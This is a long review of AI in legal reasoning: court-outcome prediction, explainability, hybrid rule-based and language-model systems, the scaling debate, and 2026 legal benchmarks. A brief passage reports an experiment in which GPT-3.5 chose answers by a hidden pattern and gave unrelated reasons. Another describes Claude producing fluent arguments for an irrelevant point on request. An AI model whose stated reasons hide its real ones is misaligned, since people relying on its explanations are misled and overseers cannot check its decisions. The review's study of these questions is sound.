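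Prakken gives a less flattering example from the Groningen group's follow-up study. The three phrases that most strongly predicted a violation were "district prosecution office", "the district prosecutor" and "the first applicant". None of these is a reason to find a violation, but they may be common in complaints from certain countries, or in certain kinds of proceedings, where the court often finds one. The group also trained a program on only the judges' surnames, and it predicted the outcome correctly about 65 per cent of the time.

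Neural networks have no such list of weights, so researchers estimate which passages influenced the answer and compare them with passages that lawyers consider important. Santosh and colleagues review several of these comparisons. In 2021 Chalkidis and others trained a model to pick out the paragraphs that supported a finding of a violation, but its choices did not match a legal expert's well. Later studies of Strasbourg and Indian cases had only moderate success with methods such as integrated gradients, which starts from a blank input, changes it step by step into the real text, and adds up how much each word moves the prediction.

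In experiments in 2022, Santosh found evidence that BERT models relied on shallow cues in Strasbourg cases. Adversarial training, which penalises a model for using cues that researchers want it to ignore, reduced the problem, but the passages the model relied on still matched the experts' choices poorly.

Whether highlighted passages help readers is a separate question from whether a lawyer would have chosen the same ones. *Scalable and explainable legal prediction* (Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2021) tested whether highlighting helped 61 people predict decisions. It used an attention network, which learns how much weight to give each part of a text, and highlighted the parts with the most weight. The network could predict the decisions, but the highlighting did not demonstrably make people faster or more accurate. This may be because highlighting shows where to look without explaining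 which rule applies or why the passage matters.

### How well do people predict?

Expecting programs to predict decisions that experts cannot predict would be unfair. According to Legal Futures' *The robot judge*, a statistical model in 2004 correctly predicted 75 per cent of a set of US Supreme Court cases, while leading academics predicted 59 per cent. Jack Mumford and colleagues in Liverpool later asked people to predict European Court of Human Rights verdicts on the right to a fair trial. According to Santosh and colleagues, the participants' answers were close to random, and knowing the field did not help.

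This makes the programs look better, but it also raises doubts about the task. A program that scores well above chance on texts where people do not is using information that they miss. But legal knowledge should help with a legal question, and here it did not, so the programs are probably not detecting what a lawyer means by a strong case. They may be using wording that reflects the outcome, or the record of a particular country. People might learn to use the same cues if, like the programs, they were first trained on hundreds of judgments with the outcomes attached.

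Mumford's result also makes the comparisons with expert annotations harder to interpret. If experts cannot tell from the facts who won, the passages they mark may not show what decided the case. A poor match shows that a program does not pick out the passages a lawyer would, which matters if lawyers are supposed to use its explanations, but it does not prove that the program missed the court's real reasons.

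### A forecast is not a justification

Floris Bex and Prakken argue that better accuracy would not solve the main problem. Judges have to justify their decisions, not predict them, and a statistical correlation is not a legal ground. In their example, a criminal judge considers it relevant that a defendant would lose his job if he went to prison. Employment is correlated with where people live, so a program trained on past sentencing decisions would find a correlation between residence and prison. But no judge could tell a defendant that he was going to prison because he lived in the Bronx, while his accomplice stayed free because he lived on Manhattan's Upper East Side.

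The argument holds even if the program always predicts the judge's decision correctly. It also applies to a judge who only wants advice, because a forecast contains nothing the judge can put in the judgment. Prakken therefore considers outcome prediction a dead end for supporting decisions in individual cases.

He extends this to lawyers, which seems too strong. Suppose a client claims €100,000, going to court would cost €10,000 win or lose, and the other side offers €40,000 to settle. If *p* is the chance of winning, going to court is worth 100,000*p* − 10,000 on average, which exceeds the offer only if *p* is above one half. A reliable estimate of *p* would help the client decide, even without reasons, though the lawyer would still need arguments to win the case. The estimate also has to come from a test on information available beforehand, which rules out most published accuracy figures.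 COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, adds that relying on forecasts may encourage lawyers to base their strategy on something other than the legal merits.

Aletras and colleagues suggested that the court could use predictions to deal with likely violations first. A judge would still decide every case on legal grounds, so Bex and Prakken's objection is weaker here. But an applicant with an unusual complaint might wait longer because nothing similar appeared in the training data.

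Prakken accepts that prediction can help scholars look for improper influences on judges. Zambrano (2025) did this in *The Judge Variable* with 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists some relevant considerations but does not specify how to weigh them. Zambrano used a language model to extract the facts from each decision, then trained conventional programs to predict whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. Programs trained on one judge's rulings reached F-scores of up to 92.85 per cent. A program trained on many judges' rulings reached 82.63 per cent, although it had 20 to 100 times as many examples.

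Zambrano concludes that the identity of the judge affects the outcome. This is plausible, but the 92.85 per cent score comes from only the best single-judge programs, and different judges may see different kinds of families. In this collection, 59 per cent of the rulings in Bourges placed the child with the mother, compared with 74 per cent in Montpellier. The programs alone are not enough to determine whether the judges or the families caused the difference. Giving the same files to several judges would be a better test, but Zambrano found recruiting them impractical.

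### Predicting the legal elements first

Some researchers tried to keep the legal reasons in their predictions by having a program find legally relevant elements in the text and derive the outcome from them. SMILE and IBP had worked this way, but SMILE depended on sentences that people had marked by hand. Branting's group designed SCALE (semi-supervised case annotation for legal explanations) for agencies that could not afford such work.

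They applied SCALE to disputes over internet domain names at the World Intellectual Property Organization. A trademark owner who wants a name transferred has to establish three things:

```
transfer  IF   name is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark
          AND  holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the name
          AND  holder registered and is using the name in bad faith
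```

Each issue has its own factors. For example, the name might contain the whole trademark, or the name's holder might have used it for an honest business before the dispute began. Annotators marked sentences in past decisions with the issue and factor they concerned and the side they favored. They also recorded what kind of statement each sentence was, such as a party's contention or a finding of fact.

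In *Scalable Methods for Annotating Legal-Decision Corpora*, Ferro, Aberdeen and colleagues describe how the group limited the amount of manual annotation. People annotated only 25 decisions. Because the panels that decide these disputes often reuse similar sentences, a program could copy the labels to matching sentences in the rest of the collection. Branting and colleagues say that the annotators needed linguistic skills, not the legal expertise required to design a set of features. Somebody still had to choose the factors, but many of them came from the organisation's written policy.

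The published experiments tested only part of this plan. The annotation of individual issues was unfinished, so the researchers predicted only the overall result, and they used a statistical program instead of the three-part rule. As a side test, they trained a support vector machine on phrases from the panels' findings, and it reached an F-score of 0.97. Its Matthews correlation, a measure on which guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, was lower at 0.82, which suggests that one side wins most of these disputes. The program's input included the panels' own conclusions, so neither figure measures how well anybody could forecast a new dispute. Prakken counts SCALE among the modestly successful attempts to extract legal elements from text.

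The Liverpool group combined the two approaches more closely for the European Court of Human Rights. Text classifiers decide which basic factors are present in a case, and an ANGELIC model derives the outcome from them using a hierarchy of factors and acceptance conditions. For example, in a complaint about slow proceedings, a classifier might detect that the case lasted nine years and that the applicant caused none of the delay. The model could then derive that the length was unreasonable and that the state violated the right to a fair trial. A lawyer who disagrees can correct a factor and run the model again.

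The main benefit of this design is its explanations. They accurately show how the program gets from the factors to an answer, because the stated rules produce that answer. The classifiers that ascribe the factors can still rely on shallow cues or on wording that reflects the outcome, so a program might ascribe a legally relevant factor for an irrelevant reason. But a person can check a single factor against the text much more easily than a bare prediction of "violation". Prakken mentions the group's related work with law firms as a success, though one still confined to small areas of law.

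### Outcome prediction in 2026

Language models have replaced phrase counts in most of this research, and the tasks have become harder. The choice of text has changed less. Santosh and colleagues observed in 2024 that most studies still took their facts from finished judgments.

In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) present a system that predicts the applicable articles of law, the charge and the prison term in Chinese criminal cases from a description of the facts. It can search statutes, precedents, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines before it answers. They found that it often failed because it searched for the wrong thing. If a defendant borrowed a phone and ran off with it, searching for the elements of fraud does not help much. The search should address whether the victim meant to give up the phone or only to lend it, since this separates fraud from theft.

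The researchers studied how legal experts search and used the findings to rewrite the system's queries. They then compared successful and failed attempts at the same case, and had a strong language model turn the differences into criteria for a good query. Training rewarded the system for meeting these criteria and for predicting the judgment correctly. This reintroduced some expert knowledge, as guidance on what to look up rather than as rules of law. The system beat other search systems on most measures.

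A lawyer can check which provisions and precedents the system looked at, but the searches do not show that its answer depended on them. Yang and colleagues count an attempt as a complete success only if the articles, the charge and the prison term all match the judgment. As with Split Up's property awards, a prison term that differs slightly from the judge's may be just as lawful, but here it counts as a mistake.

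## The arguments for combining and for scaling, 2018–2026

LegalEvolver learned from Chinese criminal cases, but its developers still drew on legal experts to teach it what to look up. People who build legal argument systems now disagree about whether the systems will always need such help. One group, mostly long-standing researchers in AI and law, wants systems to reason from explicit legal knowledge, with language models in supporting roles. Others expect general models given more text and computing power to make most hand-built knowledge unnecessary.

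### Why past decisions may be poor teachers

Bench-Capon argued briefly against learned systems in *Legal Cases* in 2018 and soon expanded the argument in *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law*. He was responding to the excitement about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using anything human players had worked out. AlphaZero raised the possibility that a program might also teach itself law from the many decisions courts had published.

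Bench-Capon's main objection is that courts make law as well as apply it. A learning program looks for a pattern in old decisions, but a judge in a new situation may create a rule that fits those decisions and differs from the one the program would have inferred. This is a good reason to expect a program that predicts outcomes to fail when the law changes. But hand-built systems also fail then, and the ANGELIC researchers recommended their method only for settled law.

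Bench-Capon is more persuasive about the quality of the data. Some precedents apply doctrine that courts have since abandoned, and removing them takes the expertise that machine learning was supposed to replace. Other decisions are wrong. He cites a 2004 British parliamentary report that gave an error rate of 50 per cent for Disability Living Allowance decisions, so a program that predicted them perfectly would also be wrong half the time.

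Prejudice causes the same trouble, because a program that predicts prejudiced decisions well has to reproduce the prejudice. Bench-Capon says that experts can find and reject a biased rule in a hand-built system. That works if the rule refers to nationality or sex. The seven-day rule for late benefit applications refers to neither, so an agency would have to study its results to learn whether it disqualified parents of sick children more often than other people.

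Bench-Capon also argued from accuracy, writing that programs that predicted outcomes had long been stuck at around 80 per cent, while hand-built systems often passed 90. But the hand-built systems started from factors that people had already found in the judgments, and the ANGELIC researchers had corrected their model on the same cases they tested it on. When IBP and a simple statistical classifier worked from the same factors, their accuracy differed by only five percentage points.

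A score above 90 per cent also means little without a baseline. In his 2019 presidential address, *Artificial Intelligence as Law*, Bart Verheij imagined a machine that always answers "guilty". According to official statistics, it would be right in 91 out of 100 Dutch criminal cases.

Most of these objections apply to programs that learn from facts and outcomes. Language models are also trained on statutes, dissents, textbooks and the later judgments that overrule earlier ones, so they might learn that a precedent is no longer good law. Bench-Capon found it hard to see how learning programs could produce arguments about purposes and values. By 2024 Prakken accepted that ChatGPT could argue like a lawyer, and asked how well it did so.

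### Joining knowledge and data

Floris Bex makes the usual argument for hybrids in *Transdisciplinary research as a way forward in AI & Law* (2023), that a single system could have both the readable legal reasoning of explicit rules and a learned model's skill with ambiguous language.

A combined system could also have the weaknesses of both approaches. For example, when SMILE extracted the wrong factors from the facts of a case, IBP reasoned from them. Usually a learned model extracts facts or rules from text and a knowledge-based program reasons with them. Bex also describes systems in which explicit knowledge explains a learned model's output or restricts what the model can learn. An explanation added afterwards may not reflect how the model reached its output, as with Split Up.

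Verheij starts from a 1967 case in which the Dutch Supreme Court considered a sign on a tower that read "The Netherlands disarm". A provincial regulation protecting the landscape seemed to forbid the sign. The court held that the regulation was not binding because it conflicted with the constitutional freedom of speech, which meant treating the sign as speech. Verheij concludes that lawyers revise their view of the facts, the rules and the result together, in a critical discussion, until they reach an answer that withstands criticism. He wants hybrid systems to do the same.

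This description of a hard case is convincing, but it specifies only what a system should do, not how to build it. A language model that drafted, criticised and revised an argument might meet that requirement without any hand-written rules. The argument for explicit knowledge therefore needs another premise, which Prakken supplies.

### Prakken's design and the problem of validation

In Prakken's design, a knowledge-based core constructs and compares the arguments, and a language model translates between the core and its users, as in the benefits-office example. The language model also helps build the core by extracting knowledge from regulations, judgments and other texts.

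His main reason for keeping the core is validation, which means establishing that the system argues well. A well-designed knowledge-based system allows three kinds of check:

- Legal experts can read its rules and say whether they are correct.
- Specialists in argumentation can examine how it applies them, for example whether an exception defeats the right rule.
- Anyone can run it on cases and judge the output.

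A language model used alone allows only the last of these, and its output is prose, which may be vague or ambiguous. Prakken adds that researchers do not yet know how to test such output properly. An exam grade measures the quality of arguments only indirectly. The model may have seen the questions during training, and developers change models so often that others may be unable to repeat a test. He expects this to matter legally too, because the European Union's AI Act classes systems that support the administration of justice as high-risk and sets requirements for transparency and human control.

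Three checks are better than one only if people can carry out the first two. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) notes that traditional logic engines typically turn the law into code that legal experts find difficult to understand as a whole. ANGELIC was much easier to read, yet its developers did not notice that they had treated reverse engineering too strictly until the program got cases wrong. The readable conditions then helped them find and fix the mistake. Inspection may be better for locating a known error than for discovering that there is one.

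The extra checks also cover only the core. Suppose the late applicant writes that her son "had a bad week", meaning that he was ill, and the language model translates this as trouble at school. The core will then reason correctly from a false premise. Somebody has to test the translation by its output, as with any other use of a language model, though this is a narrower task than judging a whole legal opinion. Prakken's example of a successful hybrid, a Dutch police tool that advises people whether to report online fraud, avoids the related difficulty of establishing whether the facts are true. It only has to decide whether a complaint would be worth investigating if it were true, and the police look into the facts later.

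Prakken also suggests checking generated arguments by converting them into a formal structure and seeing whether the steps hold. Lawyers do something similar when they read an opponent's brief, without caring how the opponent thought of it. This check can establish that one argument is sound, but it gives little evidence about whether the system's next argument will be.

### Will expertise emerge from scale?

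Santosh and colleagues, who include the builders of HYPO and VJAP, think language models make it much easier to construct explicit legal knowledge, although it remains an open question whether a model can organise a large body of law correctly. They also reject the assumption that enough data and computation will reliably produce deep expertise.

They support the second claim mainly with results from outcome prediction, where programs scored better without coming to rely on the passages experts chose. The benchmarks also recorded only who had won, even when the judges disagreed about the reasons. This is good evidence about classifiers, which output only a verdict, but weaker evidence about models that write out their arguments, and it cannot establish what larger models will do.

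The two claims are also in tension, because a model that could draft a correct set of rules for trade secrets law would have to know a good deal about trade secrets. Both can be true if the drafts save experts time but are not safe to use unchecked, so the disagreement with supporters of scale is largely over the word "reliably".

Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* discusses a 2026 paper by Gans, who shows that users tend to meet a model's errors where they most need help. A lawyer who consults a model only about unfamiliar questions could therefore see many more errors than its average score suggests. According to the essay, scaling works, but businesses still have to pay for human oversight and tests in their own field.

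### The bitter lesson applied to law

The best-known argument for scale is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which does not mention law. Sutton sees a pattern throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the added knowledge may even get in the way. Eventually a general method that uses much more computation overtakes the program. He attributes this to computing getting steadily cheaper while researchers work as if they will always have the same amount. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

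Sutton attributes Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov to massive search, but Bench-Capon points out that the program relied on chess experts for its method of evaluating positions. AlphaZero later did without that expertise, which supports Sutton's view of the long run.

The history of hand-built legal systems fits the pattern quite well. Between HYPO in the 1980s and the test of IBP in 2003, the collection of trade-secret cases that researchers had described by hand grew to only 186. Researchers who turned from trade secrets to car searches had to start again with new factors. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) describes the same problem in formal models of language, which grew only in proportion to the human effort put into them.

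Legislators, judges and commentators have written down an enormous amount of legal knowledge for their own purposes. Verheij wrote a script called Poor Man's Watson, after IBM's quiz-playing program. Given the phrase "the power to take private property for public use", it answered "eminent domain", the correct legal term, by searching Google, which found the Wikipedia page on the concept. Verheij wanted to show how little understanding such a success requires, but it also shows how useful existing text can be, because other people have already done much of the work of knowledge acquisition. They have done less of it for matters that seldom reach print, such as how a particular benefits office treats late applications.

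*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports an experiment that supports Sutton more directly. Language models learned to reason by being rewarded for good results. The model with 104 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, needed a hand-designed reward before it would structure its answers and check its own work. A model with a trillion parameters learned to do both without that reward. These are general habits of reasoning, however, and the result does not show that a larger model will know how courts treat a vague term.

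Law differs from Sutton's examples in the feedback available. The rules of chess determine who has won, so AlphaZero could learn from the result of every game it played against itself. No rule settles in the same way whether nursing a sick child is a reasonable excuse. A program can learn what judges have said about similar excuses, but more computation will not produce an official answer to a question that no court has decided.

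It also matters what kind of knowledge people build in. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of chess but no human strategy. A statute is more like the rules. The Dutch time limit for objections is six weeks because the legislature chose that number, so a program has to be given the number or read it somewhere. CATO's hierarchy of factors is closer to strategy, since it records how experts think facts bear on a claim. Sutton's argument therefore applies more strongly to hierarchies of factors than to the content of statutes. But a language model can read a statute in English, so this distinction does not show that anyone needs to translate statutes into Prolog.

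*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* offers the most interesting defence of hybrids. It accepts Sutton's history but argues that formal methods failed because annotation took too much labour, not because the formal representations were flawed. If language models can do that labour, formal systems might grow after all, depending on how much checking the draft annotations need.

Sutton's lesson favours any general method that makes good use of computation, but it does not guarantee that language models will succeed. Metavert's *Scaling Hypothesis vs The Bitter Lesson* reports that Sutton has doubts about models that only predict text.

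Commercial results for specialised legal models have been mixed. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, reported in *Introducing BigLaw Bench* that its own legal models beat the leading general ones, but seven general models later exceeded its system's score. Morano (2026) reports in *GLM-5.1 Trained Into Top Legal AI Model, Outperforms GPT-5.5* that further legal training raised an open general model's score from 85.3 to 91.3 per cent on another of Harvey's benchmarks, ahead of two leading general models. Specialisation still helped in this case, but through further training rather than a hand-built core.

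Prakken concedes that generative systems are easier to scale to a practical size, and he thinks they may eventually be reliable enough to work alone. He would still use models of legal argument to write better instructions for them and to analyse their output.

### A litigator's defence of general models

In *Automating oral argument* (2025), Adam Unikowsky, who argues cases before the US Supreme Court, writes that he believes AI will soon surpass the best human advocates there, if it hasn't already. He tested this on *Williams v. Reed*, a case he had argued. He gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs, the key precedents and a few tips on advocacy, then had it answer the justices' actual questions. He found its answers clear and responsive, and some contained arguments he had not thought of.

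Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, also found the result striking, though they note that the audio version needed substantial editing and that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. Unikowsky had reported those misunderstandings himself. He was also one of the two competitors and the only judge, so the experiment is a good demonstration of what Claude can do but weak evidence of how it compares with him.

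His answer to the problem of invented cases is sensible, because an advocate at a hearing is supposed to stay within the briefs and the record, and language models are fairly good at reporting what is in documents they are given. But relying on the briefs and the record also limits what we can learn from the experiment about knowledge acquisition, because human lawyers had already found the precedents, chosen the issues and written the briefs.

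Unikowsky also reasons that a machine that beats people at hard questions should beat them at easier ones, just as a computer that can multiply 100-digit numbers can multiply 2-digit ones. But multiplication uses the same procedure for both, whereas answering a judge may take several abilities. One is recognizing what the judge is worried about, which Claude sometimes failed to do. In another test, he insisted that Claude give three ways in which the amendment that ended Prohibition supported his case. The amendment was irrelevant to the case, but Claude produced three fluent arguments. This skill is impressive in an advocate, but it is a reason for caution when an official wants to know which side is right.

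### What accuracy can settle

Better models could settle some of this dispute, but not all of it.

| Claim made for hybrids | What would test it |
| --- | --- |
| Language models make too many legal errors | Accuracy on new cases |
| Deep expertise will not reliably emerge from scale | Accuracy of successive models on questions that take an expert |
| Learned systems lag behind changes in the law | Accuracy on cases under the new rule |
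| A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones | Changing the facts to see whether the answer changes as the reasons imply |
| A decision needs legal grounds | No experiment, since this is a requirement of law |
| Somebody must answer for the decision | No experiment, since this concerns who should hold power |

The need for legal grounds rules out a bare forecast of the outcome but not a language model, which can cite rules and precedents in a written opinion. Precedent can also influence its decisions. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal and found that whether the lower court had followed precedent strongly affected the model's decisions.

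Faithfulness is a better argument for an explicit core. Prakken describes a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and others that gave GPT-3.5 a series of multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The model then tended to choose A even when B was correct, and gave reasons unrelated to the pattern. This matters in a benefits decision, because the stated reason should also govern the next applicant's case. It might not matter much in an advocate's argument, which a judge can assess on its merits.

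Eric Posner, a law professor, said in a 2026 lecture that a person should decide close cases. He wanted a human to "flip the coin" so that people could dispute the result, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* A more accurate model would not provide this accountability, because in a truly close case neither answer is the accurate one.

Posner's point supports having a human judge, who could use either kind of system. Explicit rules have a separate advantage when an agency decides thousands of cases. The late applicant's lawyer can read the seven-day rule and ask a court to strike it down for everyone. If a language model's decisions were equally harsh on parents, the lawyer would need to collect many of them to prove it. This advantage would remain even if the model made fewer mistakes than the rule, but it depends on the agency publishing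 its rules.

### Where the predictions differ

Bench-Capon predicted that support for legal decisions would continue to resist machine learning. Verheij projected that a new kind of argumentation system would combine knowledge and data by 2025. The police fraud tool fits that description and was already in use in 2018, but Prakken still considered such successes modest in 2024. By contrast, in *An Unrestrained, Bright-Eyed View of Legal AI's Future* (2025), Covington, like Unikowsky, expects machines to outperform the best lawyers who work without AI.

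Some people who build or study legal products expect something in between. In *Context is More Important than Compute for Legal AI*, Walters (2026), an executive of the legal software company Clio, predicts that better context will matter more than better models. By context he means things such as current law, background on the client, and checklists from experts. *Of Monsters, Men, and Lawyers* (2026) likewise predicts that software with carefully written legal instructions will beat general tools by a wide margin. This needs no formal rules, but experts still have to write the instructions in plain English and keep them up to date, so part of the bottleneck would remain.

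The clearest test would be to keep a hybrid's legal rules fixed and replace its language model with stronger ones, comparing the hybrid each time with the same model working alone. If Sutton is right, the rules will help less as the models improve and will eventually limit the system's performance. If Santosh and colleagues are right, the rules will keep helping with questions that require expertise. Prakken's design implies that knowledge-based systems can spread beyond the small areas of law they have covered so far as rules become easier to draft, whereas Sutton's argument suggests that a model able to write good rules will soon gain little from them.

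## Language models tested without hand-built knowledge, 2022–2026

Judging whether explicit legal rules still help requires knowing how well language models do without them. The first result to get wide attention came in March 2023, when Daniel Katz and three colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed the American bar exam, which most lawyers there have to pass before they can practise. OpenAI put its score in about the top tenth of candidates. In 2024 Eric Martínez showed that this ranking relied on the February sitting, which attracts many people who failed in July. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 came below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays. It had still passed, and its exact rank no longer matters much because newer models are far better. Martínez's point that a ranking depends on the comparison group also applies to most of the tests that followed.

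### Short questions and exam essays

LegalBench, a collection of 162 mostly short legal tasks, allows a longer comparison. Some tasks ask whether a fact raises a particular legal issue, others what a rule says or what a contract clause means. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that evaluates models, lists these accuracies, in per cent:

| Developer | Successive models |
| --- | --- |
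| OpenAI | GPT-3.5: 64.4; GPT-4 Turbo: 80.5; GPT-5: 86.0; GPT-5.6 Sol: 87.0 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro: 70.3; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 84.3; Gemini 3 Pro: 87.0; Gemini 4 Argon: 88.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 83.1; Claude Opus 5: 87.0; Claude Fable 5: 88.6 |

Claude Fable 5 has the highest score of all. The October 2026 list includes neither its successor Fable 5.2 nor OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-4 Turbo made a little over half as many mistakes as GPT-3.5, without hand-written legal rules. Since GPT-5, scores have risen more slowly and have sometimes fallen. GPT-5.2 scored three points lower than GPT-5. This could mean that general models are running out of easy improvements in law, but some of the remaining mistakes are grading errors. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* points out that the standard grader requires an exact text match, so it rejects "the mark is fanciful" when the expected answer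 is "fanciful". The test is therefore a poor measure of differences of a point or two between the strongest models.

Essays are harder to grade but closer to legal argument. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,537 questions in English and German from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Each open question comes with a reference answer and guidance on the reasoning a good answer should contain. According to Paper Notes' summary of *LEXam*, GPT-5 scored 70.2 out of 100 on the open questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.4 and GPT-4.1 57.5. All three models date from 2025. Three language models marked each answer, and the lowest mark counted. Even experts differed noticeably in their marking. When three legal experts marked a sample of 50 questions, their marks had an average correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

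### Finished legal work

Much of a lawyer's work begins with a folder of documents and a vague request, rather than the facts and question given in an exam. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, built its Legal Agent Benchmark to imitate this work. The model receives a request like one from a law firm partner, the client's files, and tools for reading and writing documents. Each task has a list of pass-or-fail criteria covering things like facts, conclusions, citations and formatting, and the model completes the task only if it meets every one.

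Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results from November 2026 on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Gemini 4 Argon came first, completing 27.1 per cent of them. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 16.3 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 per cent. Two older language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the tasks, so nobody with legal training checked the individual results.

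Fable 5.2 surprisingly completed only about half as many tasks as two other Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. In July 2026, another testing company, Artificial Analysis (2026), had ranked Fable 5 first of 28 models on its own version of the benchmark, with 14.2 per cent of tasks complete. The two versions use different software and graders, so their scores are not directly comparable. But a reversal this large suggests that the results depend on more than legal ability, perhaps including how well a model handles files and follows submission rules.

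The share of complete tasks also makes the models look worse than they might to someone reading their work. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 per cent of the individual criteria. Harvey's training tasks, which have the same structure, average 50 criteria each. If every task had 50 criteria and the mistakes were independent, a model this accurate would complete 15 per cent of tasks (0.963⁵⁰). Gemini did better, probably because its mistakes were concentrated in certain tasks. A memo that meets 48 of 50 criteria may need only a few minutes of correction if somebody tells the lawyer where the two faults are, but otherwise she has to check the whole memo. The scoring also gives a formatting slip the same weight as a missed deadline.

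### Does further training in law help?

One test of whether general models are enough is whether further training on legal material improves them. In an early comparison, it made no clear difference either way. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, had models extract the facts and legal findings from Chinese insider-trading decisions. The general model DeepSeek-V3 filled in 77 per cent of the fields correctly, while the best of four models with extra legal training managed 62 per cent. That gap mostly reflects size, because the legal models were built from much smaller general ones, and general models of about eight billion parameters scored between 57 and 67 per cent.

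Yu and colleagues also tested whether expert guidance helped models reason about such cases. Legal experts listed six questions in the order to consider them: whether there was inside information, whether the defendant knew it, whether he traded on it, what he gained, which law applied and what the penalty should be. Another prompt told the model to work out its own order first. This consistently improved the models' reasoning, while the experts' order had mixed results. The finding supports Sutton's warning that built-in human knowledge can get in the way, though the experts' list contained very little knowledge.

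More recent legal training starts from large models and has had clearer benefits. Harvey trained its model Tenet from Kimi K3, an open general model. Harvey reports that Tenet completed almost twice as many of the private tasks in the company's benchmark as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points. Tenet also outperformed Kimi K3 on other companies' tests that it had not seen in training. But on the hardest questions in another test of professional reasoning, Tenet met 36.8 per cent of the criteria and Kimi K3 met 36.0, a difference that could easily be chance. The training seems to have taught Tenet to produce fuller and better-cited work, but little about answering hard legal questions.

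Harvey's earlier legal training of GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese GLM family, put it ahead of two leading general models on criteria met, but the trained model completed only 12.6 per cent of tasks, according to Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*. On LegalBench, the specialised GLM Legal scores 86.2 per cent, ahead of the general GLM 5.3 at 84.8 but behind the best general models. It costs less than a hundredth as much as Claude Fable 5 for the same amount of text. The LegalBench figures suggest a small gain in accuracy and a large saving in cost. This is more modest than the claim by Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher, that further training of open models can bring gains like those of several model generations.

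This training takes a lot of expert labour. Tenet learned from about 1,750 tasks with 50 criteria each, or some 87,500 statements about what good legal work contains. Experts produced part of this material and corrected part of what language models had drafted. People with legal knowledge still had to say what a good answer looks like, although, unlike ANGELIC's builders, they did not have to arrange the statements into a consistent set of rules.

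### Judging which distinctions matter

A score for a whole memo doesn't show which step of the reasoning went wrong. Zhang and colleagues used CATO's hierarchy of factors to test one step at a time. They gave models a new case and a precedent with four factors each, the winner of the precedent, and a text version of the hierarchy. The models did not need to know trade secrets law, because the prompt contained all the knowledge and the rules for applying it. The test therefore measures how well a model reasons with hand-built knowledge and doesn't show whether it could manage without that knowledge.

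The rules are stricter than the outline given earlier. Every link in the hierarchy is strong or weak, and a path of several links is strong only if all of them are. A factor gives effective support to a higher concern, such as notice of confidentiality, under these conditions:

```
effective(F, concern, case)  IF  path(F, concern) is strong
effective(F, concern, case)  IF  path(F, concern) is weak
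                             AND NOT  blocked(F, concern, case)

blocked(F, concern, case)    IF  path(F, concern) is weak
                             AND  an opposing factor in the case
                                  has a strong path to the concern
```

Suppose the plaintiff won a precedent in which the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4). The new case has no such agreement, but the parties agreed not to compete (F13), which is weakly linked to the same concern, notice of confidentiality. The plaintiff can then use F13 to play down the missing nondisclosure agreement. If the plaintiff had also waived confidentiality (F23), and F23 were strongly linked to that concern, it would block F13. The plaintiff would then have no substitute for F4, and the distinction between the cases would be harder to answer.

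The models had to list the distinctions, judge a single distinction, and list all the significant ones, meaning those that one side can emphasise and the other cannot play down. Each of the three tasks had 253 problems, and a solver worked out the correct answers. A list counted as correct only if it matched the solver's set exactly. All the models date from 2025. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, and its last column is explained below.

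| Model | List distinctions | Judge one | List all significant | Four correct judgments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92.1 | 23.3 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 85.8 | 21.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 100 | 78.7 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 77.1 | 22.5 | 35.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 64.8 | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, without thinking | 100 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

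Qwen3 did clearly better with "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Because performance fell from the second task to the third, Zhang and colleagues conclude that models fail when they have to combine several steps.

Some of this fall comes from the scoring, which requires a model to judge every distinction in a problem correctly. If a problem contains four distinctions and the judgments are independent, the last column shows how often a model with the accuracy in the second column of figures would get all four right. Qwen3's 34 per cent is close to this estimate, so its third score may reflect little more than the same error rate applied several times. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far worse than the estimate. Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions, and even with eight, GPT-5 should have been right about half the time.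 These two models seem to have had trouble managing the whole problem, unless the single distinctions in the second task were easier than those in the third.

The answer key may also contain errors. In one of the paper's worked examples, the search for a substitute factor is in the new case even when that case contains the distinguishing factor. Under the prompt's instructions, models had to search the other case. An analysis of one model's mistake follows the prompt, which suggests that the solver did too. If the solver instead followed the worked example, it would have marked some correct answers wrong.

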